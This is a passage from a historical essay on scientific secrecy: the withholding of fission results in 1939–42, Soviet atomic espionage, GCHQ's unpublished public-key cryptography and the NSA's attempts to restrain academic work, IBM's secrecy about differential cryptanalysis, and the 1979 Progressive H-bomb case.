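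In late May Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper predicting that a reactor would turn ordinary uranium into a new fissionable element, later known as plutonium. Turner had not realised that this was the easiest route to a bomb. Szilard implied in his reply that an official scheme for withholding papers was under way, and Turner asked the journal to delay his. On 15 June the *Physical Review* printed a letter by Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson of Berkeley, who had observed the first step of the process Turner had predicted but had not connected it with fission. Authors can't withhold a result because of its importance if they don't see that importance, so a voluntary scheme needs someone else to read the papers.

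Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin, who chaired a uranium subcommittee at the National Research Council, asked journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. He mailed each paper to the other members and told the editor what they thought. Harmless papers appeared as usual. The rest went to a limited number of researchers, and Breit expected to publish them eventually with their original dates and an acknowledgment of the authors' public spirit. Smyth says that Breit proposed such a committee in April, while Weart dates the decisive steps to June, but they agree that the arrangement worked. For example, the Berkeley researchers who discovered plutonium in December 1940 sent two letters to the *Physical Review*, and the details stayed out of print until after the war, according to Bernstein's *Secrets*, a review of Alex Wellerstein's book *Restricted Data*.

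Breit succeeded where Szilard had failed partly because German troops were overrunning France. Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley told Breit that he would have opposed any such procedure six months earlier. Breit also needed far fewer people to agree. Nearly all important American physics papers went through one editor, and Breit had no holdout like Joliot to persuade abroad, since scientists in the other countries were already keeping quiet. The committee's work soon dwindled because most physicists joined war projects and had nothing to submit.

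### The graphite dispute

A 1940 measurement has become the main evidence that self-censorship hurt the German project. Slow neutrons split uranium more readily than fast ones, so a reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing too many. The main candidates were graphite, a form of carbon, and heavy water, which was very scarce. Physicists use millibarns to express how readily a nucleus absorbs neutrons, and a good moderator has a low value.

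In April 1940 Fermi and Anderson measured carbon's neutron absorption cross-section at 3.0 millibarns, which was encouraging. When Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the figure, Fermi "really lost his temper", but he kept it secret after Pegram asked him to. In January 1941 Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen in Heidelberg arrived at 7.5 millibarns. The Germans gave up on carbon and turned to heavy water, of which they never had enough. Weart argues that publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war, because it could have shown the Germans that their own figure was wrong.

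Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, explain the German choice differently. They recalculated the wartime measurements with modern data and found that Bothe's main problem was boron in his graphite. Boron absorbs neutrons so strongly that a few parts per million matter. By their calculation, Bothe's graphite had an absorption cross-section of 7.7 millibarns, compared with 4.1 for the best graphite in Fermi's first reactor, which started up in December 1942. The figure for pure carbon is about 3.2.

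The Germans found this out without Fermi's help when Wilhelm Hanle detected the boron within months of Bothe's experiment. In February 1942, a German army review acknowledged the impurities but called it "practically impossible" to make purer carbon. Petroleum coke, the best raw material for graphite, had stopped arriving from America in January 1940, and German steelmakers needed all the coke they could get. The Americans nearly gave up on graphite too. They were able to continue because they had an unusually pure coke from Pennsylvania and a government that could requisition a manufacturer's production within a week.

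Fermi's secret figure was also unreliable. Park and colleagues think it was close to the true value because of errors in the experiment. When Fermi's colleagues repeated the measurement in 1942, they got 4.9.

A measurement can still help win funding if it is wrong or right only by luck. Smyth reports that the Columbia result helped those pressing for more support in May 1940, and a month later advisers recommended spending about $140,000 on uranium and carbon. If German officials had read the same figure in a journal that spring, they might have looked harder for pure graphite while the war was going well for them. But Werner Heisenberg, the best-known physicist in the German project, had already predicted 3.0 millibarns from theory, and the Germans trusted Bothe's measurement over his prediction. They lacked the coke in any case, so Fermi's silence probably made little difference to their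 project.

The secrecy may have hindered the British more. Joliot's colleagues had fled to England, where they kept working with heavy water, and British physicists followed their lead and thought carbon an unlikely choice. Soviet physicists did not take carbon seriously at first either.

### What Flerov noticed

In 1942 Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist who had become an army lieutenant, saw that recent foreign journals no longer carried articles on nuclear subjects. He concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on a nuclear weapon and wrote to Stalin to recommend a Soviet bomb project, as Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров* ("The Russian physicist Georgy Flerov was born in 1913") recounts.

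Flerov had more reason than most to notice, because two years earlier he and Konstantin Petrzhak had discovered that uranium sometimes splits without being struck by a neutron, and no American had responded. The bookseller Ptak quotes Igor Golovin, who worked on the Soviet project, as later saying that this complete lack of response helped convince the Soviets that the Americans were developing a bomb.

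The missing papers suggested that the people best able to judge thought a weapon was worth pursuing, though their absence did not reveal a method. Breit could not easily have prevented this. His committee let harmless papers through, but the physicists who might have written them had left for war work. Filling the gap would have required leading physicists to spend their time writing plausible papers on unimportant questions.

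Stalin had other sources besides Flerov's letter, which popular accounts sometimes treat as the origin of the Soviet bomb. Högselius and Klüppelberg write in *Bomb Geographies* that Soviet spies reported British and American work on a fission weapon shortly after Germany invaded in June 1941, and that these reports made the Kremlin take more interest in its own nuclear scientists. The Wilson Center, which publishes documents from Soviet archives, says that pressure from scientists and the intelligence together led Stalin to start a small programme in late 1942 or early 1943. According to a note in a University of Maryland archive, two physicists in Ukraine had proposed a nuclear weapon, and secrecy about it, without knowing of the Western work.

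### Fuchs, Hall and the others

The Manhattan Project, the American bomb project, had its weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico. As the historian Alex Wellerstein points out in *Why spy?* (2015), security officers there read letters and listened to telephone calls but did not catch a single spy.

Klaus Fuchs, a German-born communist, came to America with a group of British scientists. The British vouched for him, and the Americans did not check further. He worked on methods for separating the fissionable kind of uranium, then moved to Los Alamos in August 1944, where he had access to everything about the weapon. Theodore Hall was nineteen when he decided to help the Soviet Union. As an old man, he said he had wanted a balance of power. Wellerstein suspects that youthful arrogance played a large part, since it is easier to talk about the balance of power in 1997 than in 1944.

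Fuchs and Hall passed information through different couriers. This gave Soviet officials, who did not entirely trust what they received, two accounts to compare. It also protected Hall. When Fuchs's courier, Harry Gold, confessed in 1950, he had no information to give about Hall, and prosecutors never charged Hall. Gold had also carried sketches from David Greenglass, a machinist at Los Alamos. Historians did not identify another Manhattan Project spy, Oscar Seborer, until 2019, according to *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in US Manhattan Project* (The Moscow Times, 2019).

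Three known spies at one laboratory is a high rate, even without counting Seborer, who also worked there. If 3,000 people worked at Los Alamos for two years each, which is only a guess, each person's chance of passing on secrets was 0.0005 per year. That is about twice the highest rate that Grimes derived from his three scandals. His formula also assumes that a leak makes a secret public, but a spy's employer may keep guarding a secret that it has already lost. The British did not arrest Fuchs until early 1950, some months after the Soviet test.

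Howard Morland, a writer on nuclear weapons, commented under Wellerstein's essay that the Manhattan Project's spies all worked for an ally, and that he knew of nothing the Germans or Japanese had learned from spies. The project may have kept its secret from Germany while losing it to the Soviet Union because some of its staff sympathised with the Soviets.

Igor Kurchatov, the physicist in charge of the Soviet project, had to use the stolen information without revealing that it existed. He proposed promising lines of research and suggested ideas in meetings and seminars, according to the Carnegie Corporation of New York's (1995) description of a book by the historian David Holloway. His colleagues then did the research themselves. In September 1944 Kurchatov was still complaining to Lavrenti Beria, the head of the secret police, about weak support. Even on the eve of the first American test,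 in July 1945, Soviet leaders who knew a good deal about the Manhattan Project saw no need to hurry. One intelligence officer attributed this to Beria's distrust of the reports.

Three years of secret reports had got Kurchatov only a small project. Hiroshima then showed the whole world that an atomic bomb was possible, and the project grew into an industry. The New York Review of Books recounts that Stalin authorised a crash programme immediately after the bombing and Kurchatov could have anything he asked for.

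### What espionage saved

Within days of the bombings in August 1945, the American government itself published a second hint, Henry Smyth's official history, known as the Smyth Report. It left out how to build the weapon but described the lines of research the project had followed. Readers learned, for instance, that carbon absorbed fewer neutrons than expected, the finding Szilard had fought to keep out of print five years earlier.

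After the war, some scientists opposed tighter secrecy, arguing that the only secret had ever been that the bomb worked, and that Hiroshima had revealed it. Congress nevertheless put tighter secrecy into law in 1946. According to Wellerstein, General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, and other well-informed generals thought by contrast that a newcomer would have to reinvent many industrial techniques, and that secrecy was worthwhile if it made this slower and more expensive. Wellerstein sees some merit in both arguments. The scientists were asking whether secrecy could preserve an American monopoly permanently, while the generals wanted only to delay other countries.

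The American monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted about four years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, with Flerov present, which was earlier than American forecasts had predicted. Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* cites a 1946 estimate of five years, which pointed to 1951. Arthur Compton, who had directed one of the Manhattan Project's main laboratories, said in 1948 that it would take until at least 1952 and that he would not be surprised if it took until 1970.

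*Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), a report by the US Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, estimated that spies had advanced the Soviet atomic project by 18 months or more and called Fuchs by far the most damaging. The committee based this figure on how much further ahead the American project would have been if it had known early in the war what the Soviets knew by the end of 1945. It had no access to Soviet records and did not count Hall among the known spies. The Federation of American Scientists later mentioned estimates of about two years.

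If espionage saved the Soviet Union 18 months to two years, it would otherwise have tested its bomb in 1951, as the 1946 forecast implied. But this agreement may be a coincidence. Wellerstein thinks the time saved is very hard to estimate, because Soviet scientists repeated all of the work independently. They could, however, skip dead ends. The Americans had built three plants to produce fissionable uranium, each using a different process, and the process Fuchs had worked on proved far better than the other two.

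Even with stolen papers, the Soviet Union had to build its own plants to produce fissionable material. Wellerstein says producing that material is most of the work of making a nuclear weapon, and Soviet engineers had to work out most of it on their own. They also needed uranium ore. According to Kirkus Reviews, Holloway describes hundreds of thousands of prisoners working in the mines and elsewhere. RAND analysts, whose report was quoted in Time's *Science* column, thought that by 1945 the Russians should not have been too far behind the Americans in knowledge and skill. If so, most of the four years went into building mines, reactors and factories, and better secrecy at Los Alamos would not have slowed that work much.

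## Public-key cryptography, 1970 to 1997

Public-key cryptography lets two people who have never met exchange secret messages over a line that anyone can tap. Three employees of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, worked it out between 1970 and 1974, but the agency did not disclose it until 1997. By 1977 American academics had independently found the same methods and published them. Although no insider leaked the British secret, GCHQ had its first practical method to itself for less than four years. The NSA, which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, tried to slow the academics down and mostly failed. By contrast, a codebreaking technique that IBM and the NSA knew by the mid-1970s was not published until about 1990.

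### How the method works

Before public-key cryptography, two people who wanted to write to each other in cipher first had to share a secret key. Armies had to produce, deliver and guard these keys in huge numbers. *The Growth and Development of Public Key Cryptography* (Cocks, 2008) describes this work as "very labour intensive" by the 1960s, when demand for secure communications was growing rapidly. With public-key cryptography, a recipient makes two keys. She publishes one, which anyone can use to encipher a message to her, and keeps the other secret to decipher it.

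The best-known version is RSA, named after Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT. Suppose the recipient picks two prime numbers, 3 and 11, and publishes their product, 33, and an exponent, 3. To send her the number 4, someone calculates 4³ = 64, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31.

To decipher it, the recipient subtracts one from each of her primes and multiplies the results, 2 and 10, to get 20. She then looks for a number that leaves a remainder of 1 when she multiplies it by the public exponent and divides by 20. The number 7 works, because 3 × 7 = 21. She raises 31 to the 7th power, which gives 27,512,614,111, and divides by 33, leaving a remainder of 4.

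An eavesdropper knows 33, 3 and 31, but to find the 7 he has to split 33 into its primes. That is easy for 33, but nobody has published a practical way to do it on ordinary computers when each prime has hundreds of digits.

The method is to publish the product of two large primes and have people encipher a message by raising it to a power. The GCHQ mathematician Clifford Cocks described his version in about a page, in *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'* (Cocks, 1973). He used the product itself as the exponent, so his sender would raise 4 to the 33rd power (with these primes the remainder is again 31). He estimated that an eavesdropper would need about N^(1/4) steps to split a product N into its primes. For a hundred-digit product that is 10^25 steps, while the sender and recipient would need a few million at most. Mathematicians have since found faster ways to split such numbers, so people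 now use longer ones.

### Inside and outside GCHQ

James Ellis, who started the work at GCHQ, had assumed like everyone else that secret messages required a shared secret. Ellis recalls in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that nobody had a reason to look for something that seemed so clearly impossible. Then he came across a 1944 Bell Telephone report on secure speech. Its unknown author had suggested that the recipient add noise to the line while the other person spoke and subtract it afterwards. The noise would hide the speech from an eavesdropper, and the two people needed no key agreed in advance because the recipient helped to hide the message.

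One night in bed, Ellis wondered whether ordinary written messages could also be enciphered with the recipient's help, and he found a proof within a few minutes. His January 1970 paper describes a scheme with three enormous public tables. The recipient picks a random number k, looks it up in the first table and sends the result, x, to the sender. The sender looks up x and the message in the second table and sends back the result, z. Anyone who knows both z and k can look up the message in the third table. If the tables are large and random enough, an eavesdropper can't work back from x to k. Ellis had proved that such a scheme was possible, but he had no practical way to carry it out because nobody could build tables of that size.

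GCHQ took almost four more years to find a practical method. Clifford Cocks found it in 1973, just after joining the agency, according to Chalkdust's *In conversation with Clifford Cocks*. Two months later Malcolm Williamson proposed another method, in which the sender and recipient each add a layer of encryption and then remove their own.

Williamson later thought of a simpler scheme for agreeing on a key. Two people start from two public numbers, say 2 and 11. One secretly picks 3, works out 2³ = 8, and sends 8. The other secretly picks 4, works out 2⁴ = 16, divides by 11 and sends the remainder, 5. The first person then raises 5 to the 3rd power, and the second raises 8 to the 4th. When they divide the results by 11, both get a remainder of 4, so they share a key that neither of them sent. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published almost exactly this scheme in November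 1976. They did not know about the British work, according to the US Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*.

The dates below come from the references in Ellis's history.

| Result | Inside GCHQ | Outside | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Encryption without a shared secret is possible | Ellis, January 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, June 1976 | 6 years 5 months |
| A method based on the product of two primes | Cocks, November 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, April 1977 | 3 years 4 months |
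| Key agreement by raising numbers to powers | Williamson, August 1976 | Diffie and Hellman, November 1976 | 3 months |
| A method based on the knapsack problem, a puzzle about sums | None | Ralph Merkle and Hellman, October 1977 | None |

The three-month gap understates Williamson's lead, because he wrote his scheme down long after he thought of it. In the meantime, Ellis described the scheme to colleagues so often that some of them credited him with it.

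The two groups' methods were similar even in their details, which Clancy's review of independent discovery suggests is unusual. Ellis called the differences between Cocks's method and RSA superficial. There may be few good mathematical methods for public-key encryption, whereas engineers can often achieve a goal in many ways.

The outsiders also went from the idea to a method based on primes in ten months, much faster than GCHQ. Once Diffie and Hellman had published the problem, any mathematician could try to solve it, while GCHQ could ask only people it trusted. But Cocks solved it soon after he joined GCHQ, so the agency may have needed the right person rather than more people.

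GCHQ published the first of six internal papers on 16 December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died. *Going to War over Prime Numbers* describes the parallel with academic research as astonishing "if authentic and complete". The caveat is fair, because the evidence comes from the agency that claims priority. In his history, written ten years earlier, Ellis explained that cryptographers usually reveal their secrets only once it is clear that further secrecy brings no benefit.

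By 1997 the method had been public for twenty years, so any reason GCHQ still had for secrecy must have been something other than protecting it. LinuxSecurity's *GCHQ's Role In Advancing Public Key Cryptography For Online Security*, which draws on an interview with Cocks and GCHQ's former chief scientist Ralph Benjamin, says the agency wanted to hide how closely it worked with the NSA.

Keeping the secret for 24 years was less remarkable than it sounds. Grimes derived a range of leak rates from three scandals. If 200 people knew the secret, which is only a guess, his highest rate gives about a 31% chance that none of them would reveal it in that time, and his lowest gives a 98% chance.

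It is hard to find anything GCHQ gained from its head start. Ellis would not discuss applications. In 1998 Schneier on Security's *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* argued that the British had not seen the method as a way to distribute keys, and had not thought of digital signatures, which let anyone check who sent a message. The claim about keys is doubtful, since both Ellis and Cocks say the burden of distributing them prompted the research. But Ellis's history mentions no GCHQ work on signatures, which later became one of the main uses of public-key cryptography. Around 1980 the NSA's specialists still doubted that the method would catch on, because it needed very large numbers and a stranger could easily pose as someone else.

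### The Meyer letter and the secrecy orders

The NSA accepted that Diffie and Hellman had used no classified material but still regarded their technique as classified, according to an internal history quoted in Stanford Magazine's *Keeping Secrets* (2014). The agency also reviewed grant applications to the National Science Foundation, and it missed a chance to stop RSA when it approved Rivest's application for the grant that later funded his work on it. The internal history says the proposal was "so general that the Agency did not spot the threat".

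In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which had published Hellman's papers and was about to hold a conference on related work. He warned that articles on cryptography fell under the export rules for weapons, and that the IEEE and its authors could face prosecution. He gave only his home address, but reporters from *Science* found that he worked for the NSA.

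Bobby Inman, who became the NSA's director on the day Meyer wrote the letter, denied that the agency had tried to suppress academic work. A Senate committee also found that Meyer had acted on his own initiative, as Wallerstein (1982) reports in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*. (This is Mitchel Wallerstein, not the nuclear historian Alex Wellerstein.)

Hellman asked Stanford's lawyer, John Schwartz, for advice. In a memo, Hellman conceded that secrecy about cryptography had helped the Allies in the Second World War. But he argued that businesses now kept valuable information on computers, and that poor commercial ciphers were themselves a threat to national security. He had already asked the NSA which subjects to avoid, and its staff had refused to tell him. Answering such a question reveals what the agency considers important, but without an answer,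 researchers can't avoid those subjects even if they want to.

Schwartz thought publication was legal. He told Hellman that Stanford would defend him if he was prosecuted but couldn't go to jail for him. At the conference, on 10 October, Hellman presented the papers of his students Merkle and Steve Pohlig himself, because a long court case would have been harder on them than on a tenured professor. The students stood beside him on stage. The government took no action. *Scientific American* had already described RSA in August, and 7,000 people had asked MIT for the full report.

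The government had more power over inventors who applied for patents. In October 1977 the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee applied for a patent on an encryption device invented by George Davida, a professor there. Six months later the Patent Office ordered him to keep the device's principles secret or face a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. The office didn't give a reason, an end date or a way to appeal.

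The office withdrew the order in June 1978 after protests. According to Bremer (1978), in *Letter from Howard W. Bremer to Reagan Scurlock*, the usual way to contest such an order was to show that others had already published the material. The applicants did not need to try this, because the university administration apparently got the order lifted.

Three engineers in Seattle received a similar secrecy order for a cheap voice scrambler. The NSA's internal history, quoted in a reader's comment under Schneier on Security's *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (2021), describes how the agency decided. Its research and communications security staff opposed secrecy because the invention relied on well-known techniques, and one official thought it "too late to try to close the door". The operations staff wanted the order, and Inman chose to "err on the side of national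 security".

The inventors took their story to *Science*, and Senator Warren Magnuson demanded that they get a hearing. The order ended on 11 October 1978, after the NSA decided the danger was less severe than it had first thought, according to Reason's *Data Privacy*. The two orders gave the inventions far more publicity than a patent usually brings.

### Inman's case for restraint

Inman first sought a law like the one on atomic secrets, but Congress and the Carter administration wanted fewer Pentagon controls, and his bill did not pass. In January 1979 he gave the first public speech by an NSA director. He said that some people worried the government had too much power over cryptography outside the NSA, but "in candor, my concern is that the government has too little" (quoted in *Regulating Contested Reality*, Technology's Stories). By 1980 the Justice Department had concluded that applying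 the weapons export rules to publications was unconstitutional.

According to Wallerstein, the NSA had three main worries about open research. Foreign governments might adopt ciphers the agency couldn't break, they might learn that their existing ciphers were weak, and someone might publish a discovery that weakened American codes. Delaying the spread of a result by even ten years could be valuable, because cipher equipment stays in service for decades. Some American machines in use in 1982 dated from shortly after the Second World War, and the agency was designing others to last through 2030.

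In 1980 the American Council on Education set up a group of nine, including mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's chief lawyer, to look for a compromise. They rejected compulsory review, partly because they had no security clearances and could not judge how much secrecy was necessary. They recommended instead that the NSA invite authors to send it their papers when they submitted them to a journal. The agency would explain any objections as far as it could. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, with two members appointed by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Authors and publishers remained free to ignore the process.

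Davida was the only member of the group to vote against the plan. He argued that nobody could reliably separate basic research from knowledge that applied directly to real systems. He also feared that voluntary review would lead to compulsory review, and that the NSA would cite the group's report as evidence that controls were necessary. Hellman accepted the plan, but said that under a legal ban researchers would "give 100 talks before they submit it for publication".

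By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and raised concerns about two, which it resolved with the authors. This suggests the scheme did little harm to research. It is weak evidence of how well the scheme protected secrets, because Diffie, Hellman and the MIT group had published their main results years earlier. The agency worried that a "blockbuster" paper might slip through, particularly because its review ran at the same time as the journal's. MIT, for example, sent its cryptography papers to the NSA and to other experts simultaneously, so those experts could read a result before the agency objected.

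Conditions for the scheme were unusually good. Cryptography had only a few dozen researchers, who published fewer than a hundred papers a year, and the NSA was well qualified to judge their work. The scheme lasted about a decade, and Inman said it "fell apart" as the uses of cryptography multiplied.

The NSA had more success through funding and standards, over which it had more control. For instance, it got the Office of Naval Research to agree to coordinate its grants with the agency. But when the NSA offered to fund Adleman's research in place of the National Science Foundation, he feared that it would classify the results, and he eventually got his grant from the foundation.

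Inman later said he had overestimated the danger. Foreign governments adopted the new methods more slowly than he had expected, and hardly anyone outside government wanted them. He told Stanford Magazine that, in hindsight, he would have wanted to know how quickly the new systems could protect companies' information. Hellman also had second thoughts. He still believed he would have done most of what he did, but he said he had listened to his ego instead of trying to work out what was right. He realised this while watching a documentary in which Manhattan Project scientists explained why they had kept working on the bomb after Germany's defeat.

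### Differential cryptanalysis

The NSA had also helped with a cipher that IBM was developing for banks. In 1977 this cipher, in which both sides share a key, became an American standard called the Data Encryption Standard (DES). The government published the cipher in full but not the reasons for its design. Critics suspected that the NSA had weakened it, and they were partly right, because the agency had wanted a 48-bit key instead of a 64-bit one and settled with IBM on 56 bits.

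IBM also kept secret that its designers knew by 1974 about differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way to break ciphers, and had strengthened DES against it. *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (Coppersmith, 1994) explains how. Coppersmith was one of the designers, so he had an interest in defending the cipher's reputation, but he also gives the design rules, which anyone can check against the published tables.

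The attack uses pairs of messages. A cipher like DES repeatedly mixes part of the key into the message by flipping every bit where the key has a 1. For example, the key 1010 turns the messages 0110 and 0011 into 1100 and 1001. The two messages differ in their second and fourth bits both before and after this step. A codebreaker who knows the difference between two messages before the step therefore knows the difference after it, without knowing the key.

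DES then passes the bits through tables that scramble them slightly unevenly. For one table and one particular difference between two inputs, there are sixteen conceivable differences between the outputs. If all were equally common, each would occur for 2 of the 32 possible input pairs, but one occurs for 8. A codebreaker can have the target's machine encrypt a huge number of chosen pairs, look for those that come out with the expected difference, and use them to work out parts of the key.

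The IBM team chose the tables to make these patterns as unhelpful to an attacker as possible. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir's best attack on the full cipher, found later, was impractical because it needed about 160 trillion chosen messages. After discussions with the NSA, IBM kept its design rules secret because publishing them would have revealed this method of attack, which worked against many other ciphers and gave the United States an advantage.

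Nothing about the attack appeared in the open literature for fourteen years. In 1988 Bert den Boer used some of the same ideas to break a version of FEAL, a cipher from the Japanese telephone company NTT. Biham and Shamir began to investigate the attack that year, and in 1989 Shamir demonstrated a result against a shortened DES without explaining how he got it. Sean Murphy published the method in 1990, in an attack on a newer version of FEAL, and Biham and Shamir soon followed with several papers. Coppersmith did not confirm until 1994 that IBM had known about the attack the whole time.

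The secret lasted about four times as long as Cocks's. Better discipline among insiders can't explain the difference, since no one at GCHQ disclosed his result either. Outsiders must have taken longer to find it, and there are several plausible reasons.

Many people wanted public-key cryptography because strangers needed a way to protect the messages they sent each other over computer networks. But a method for breaking ciphers mattered most to agencies that already intercepted messages. There were also few academic cryptographers, and public-key methods had given them a new subject to work on.

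The design of DES probably helped to hide differential cryptanalysis. DES was the obvious cipher for outsiders to study, but IBM had designed it to resist the attack. Researchers worked out several of the design rules from the published tables without seeing their purpose. Many suspected a trap door, a weakness that would let the NSA read messages, so it was easy to misread evidence that the design made DES stronger. FEAL was a much easier target, and once researchers turned to it, two of them published similar attacks within about two years.

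Keeping the attack secret also caused problems. IBM couldn't answer the rumours of a trap door without revealing the method, so distrust of DES persisted for years. NTT's designers, who apparently did not know about the attack, produced a cipher that was vulnerable to it.

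## Government attempts to stop publication

In March 1979 the American government obtained a court order against a magazine article about the hydrogen bomb. It gave up six months later, after a newspaper printed another writer's account of the same secret. In December 2011 a government advisory board asked two journals to leave out the details of experiments on bird flu, and changed its mind about three months later. Some people who worry about AI now want governments to restrict the publication of AI methods, or to ban some of the research. These proposals face legal obstacles in the United States. They also face a practical problem seen in both earlier cases, where other people already knew part of the information by the time officials objected.

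### The born-secret rule

Most government secrets are secret because an official decided to classify them. Information about nuclear weapons, however, is "born secret", meaning American law treats it as classified from the moment someone conceives it, as the reference publisher EBSCO explains. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 calls this information Restricted Data, which includes all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of the nuclear material they need, and the use of that material to produce energy, except data the government has declassified.

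The lawyer James Goodale described the consequences in *'Born Classified'* (1979). The government does not have to show that it ever classified the information, or that anyone leaked it or took it from government files. A physicist working alone at home who discovered the principle of a weapon would possess Restricted Data. She would break the law by telling anyone if she had reason to believe that doing so would injure the United States or help a foreign nation. The rule covers independent discovery, which trade-secret law permits.

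Such a rule achieves little if newcomers can easily work out the secret from published sources. The Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in California, whose Livermore branch designed nuclear weapons, tested whether they could between May 1964 and April 1967. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019), the laboratory hired three physicists with new doctorates and little or no experience of nuclear physics, and asked them to design a nuclear bomb from unclassified information. The "Nth country" was whichever country might build the bomb next.

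The participants succeeded, at least on paper. The National Security Archive's *1960s "Nth Country Experiment" Foreshadows Today's* (2003) reports that they said in interviews they had learned their device would have been about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. A State Department notice later published by the Archive says the three worked part-time for about three years. That is less than nine person-years of work, which any government could afford.

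Wellerstein is more sceptical in *Reexamining the Nth Country Experiment* (2012). He has a hunch that the result would have been different with three more advanced physicists who had relevant experience and some knowledge of engineering and chemistry. He also points out that a country with a paper design still has to produce the nuclear material, shape the parts and assemble them without killing anyone. The three newcomers also knew from the start that a bomb was possible, which Szilard and Fermi had not known in 1939. The experiment therefore shows that by the 1960s secrecy about the basic design of an atomic bomb gained little time, but it doesn't show how long the first discovery would have taken.

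The government released part of the laboratory's report in 1995. The censors' cuts included material from a bibliography of the unclassified publications the physicists had read. These cuts made some sense, because a reading list spares a newcomer from searching thousands of works for the few useful ones. The government relied on a similar argument in court in 1979.

### The Progressive case

Howard Morland, a former Air Force pilot who opposed nuclear weapons, set out to describe how a hydrogen bomb works. This weapon uses an atomic bomb to set off a much larger explosion, and its design was more closely guarded than the atomic bomb's. According to Kirkus Reviews, he pieced the account together from encyclopedias, college physics textbooks, technical articles, interviews with scientists, and government-approved visits to weapons plants. He wanted readers to think of the bomb as a real machine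 instead of an abstract idea.

*The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, had commissioned the article. On 27 February 1979 its managing editor sent the Department of Energy a copy to check for accuracy. Officials replied that it contained Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite those parts. The editors refused, and on 8 March the government sued. The next day Judge Robert Warren temporarily barred the magazine from publishing the disputed information. This was a prior restraint, an order that forbids publication in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. American courts are very reluctant to issue such orders.

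In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), the magazine argued that any diligent reader could find the information in public sources. The government replied that the article contained previously unpublished material, and that public facts can become dangerous when someone selects and combines them. Warren sided with the government because he had not found some of the article's main concepts in public sources and thought that Morland had needed real skill to recognise which facts mattered.

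He thought the article might help a medium-sized country avoid failed approaches and build a hydrogen bomb sooner, though it wasn't a do-it-yourself guide. The country would still need large industries and many capable scientists. To show how long experts can miss a simple idea, he cited an error by French physicists in the late 1930s. They had not fully accounted for neutrons from one fission causing further fissions, and no nuclear physicist noticed for about a year. He also observed that only five countries had the hydrogen bomb some 26 years after the first American test.

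Two Supreme Court cases limited what Warren could do. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the court said that a government could stop a newspaper from printing the sailing dates of troopships in wartime. In 1971, it refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of American decisions on Vietnam. Warren said the Pentagon Papers dealt with past events, and that the government had given no convincing reason to fear more than embarrassment. The Atomic Energy Act, by contrast, expressly forbade disclosing Restricted Data. Warren compared the article to a report of troop movements in wartime.

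Warren's main argument was that wrongly stopping the article would seriously infringe the freedom of the press but could be corrected later, whereas wrongly allowing it might lead to nuclear war. He offered mediation by a panel of scientists, journalists and a lawyer. The two sides did not settle, and he issued a preliminary injunction, which kept the ban in force until a trial.

The strength of this kind of argument depends on how likely each mistake is as well as how bad it would be, but Warren never estimated how much the article would raise the risk of war. Any government could use the same reasoning to ban a publication by naming a sufficiently terrible outcome, however unlikely.

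The injunction also made the article more useful to a weapons designer. An untested description by a freelance writer might be wrong, and a foreign scientist could waste months on it. But Warren wrote in his published findings that the article was more accurate and comprehensive than anything in print. The born-secret rule makes such confirmation hard to avoid, because the government can't sue over a description of a weapon without implying that some of it is true.

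Other people then began to look for the same information. Physicists at Argonne National Laboratory wrote to Senator John Glenn, pointing out public sources that revealed the secret. The Department of Energy classified their letter, but seven newspapers printed it, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive, Inc*. When the magazine asked Warren to lift the injunction, he answered with a classified opinion that the defendants could not read.

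Charles Hansen, a computer programmer in California, wrote his own account in a letter to Senator Charles Percy and sent copies to several newspapers. The government obtained an order against a student paper in Berkeley, but on 16 September the *Madison Press Connection* printed the letter, with a diagram. The Justice Department gave up trying to suppress the articles the next day (The Harvard Crimson, *Government Gives Up Efforts To Suppress H-Bomb Articles*). The US Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed the case on 1 October (*United States v. Progressive, Inc*, 1979), so no higher court decided whether the born-secret rule is constitutional. *The Progressive* published Morland's article in November.

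It is unclear how much of this was independent discovery. Hansen wrote after months of publicity about Morland's article, so he knew that a private citizen could work out the secret. *H-Bomb Scientists Suspected of Leaks* (Babcock and O'Toole, 1979) reports that energy officials suspected sympathetic scientists at Argonne and Livermore of helping the writers, who insisted that they had used only public information. Even without deliberate leaks, Morland's interviews and plant visits gave him more than a library could. An expert who knows a secret can easily help an interviewer by correcting a wrong guess or declining to answer a question.

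The department was more restrained in 2015, when the physicist Kenneth Ford wrote a history of the hydrogen bomb. It asked for extensive changes but did not try to compel them or block publication, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *H-Bomb History Published Over Government Objections* (2015). *The New York Times* reported the dispute, and the book ranked first in several Amazon subject categories.

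### What foreign scientists already knew

During the injunction, the physicists Hans Bethe and Ray Kidder argued by letter about whether there was still a secret to protect. Bethe, who had led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos, had given the court a statement in favour of stopping the article. Kidder, a weapons designer at Livermore, thought officials had not shown Bethe all the evidence. Morland published their ten letters in *The 1979 Bethe-Kidder Correspondence* (2002).

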